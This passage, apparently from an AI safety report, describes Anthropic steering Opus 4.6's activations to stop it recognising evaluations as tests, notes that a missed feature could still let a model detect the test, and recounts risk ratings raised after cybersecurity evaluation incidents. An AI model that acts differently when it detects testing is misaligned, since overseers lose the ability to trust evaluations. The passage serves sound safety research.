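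Internal methods can also help here. Anthropic steered the activations of Opus 4.6 to inhibit features that might lead it to identify its situation as a test, and ran most of its important evaluations with and without this steering. The method doesn't require a complete list of features, though a feature that researchers missed could still let the model identify the test. Nanda (2025) argues in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that interpretability should be judged by how well it performs on measurable tasks, not by whether it explains the whole network, and cites as support Anthropic's work on an earlier Claude model, in which simple steering was more effective than complex methods.

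Behavioural evidence has changed one of these assessments. Anthropic (2026) rated the alignment risk of Claude Mythos 5 as very low. By the time it released Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm as "low rather than very low", because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain.
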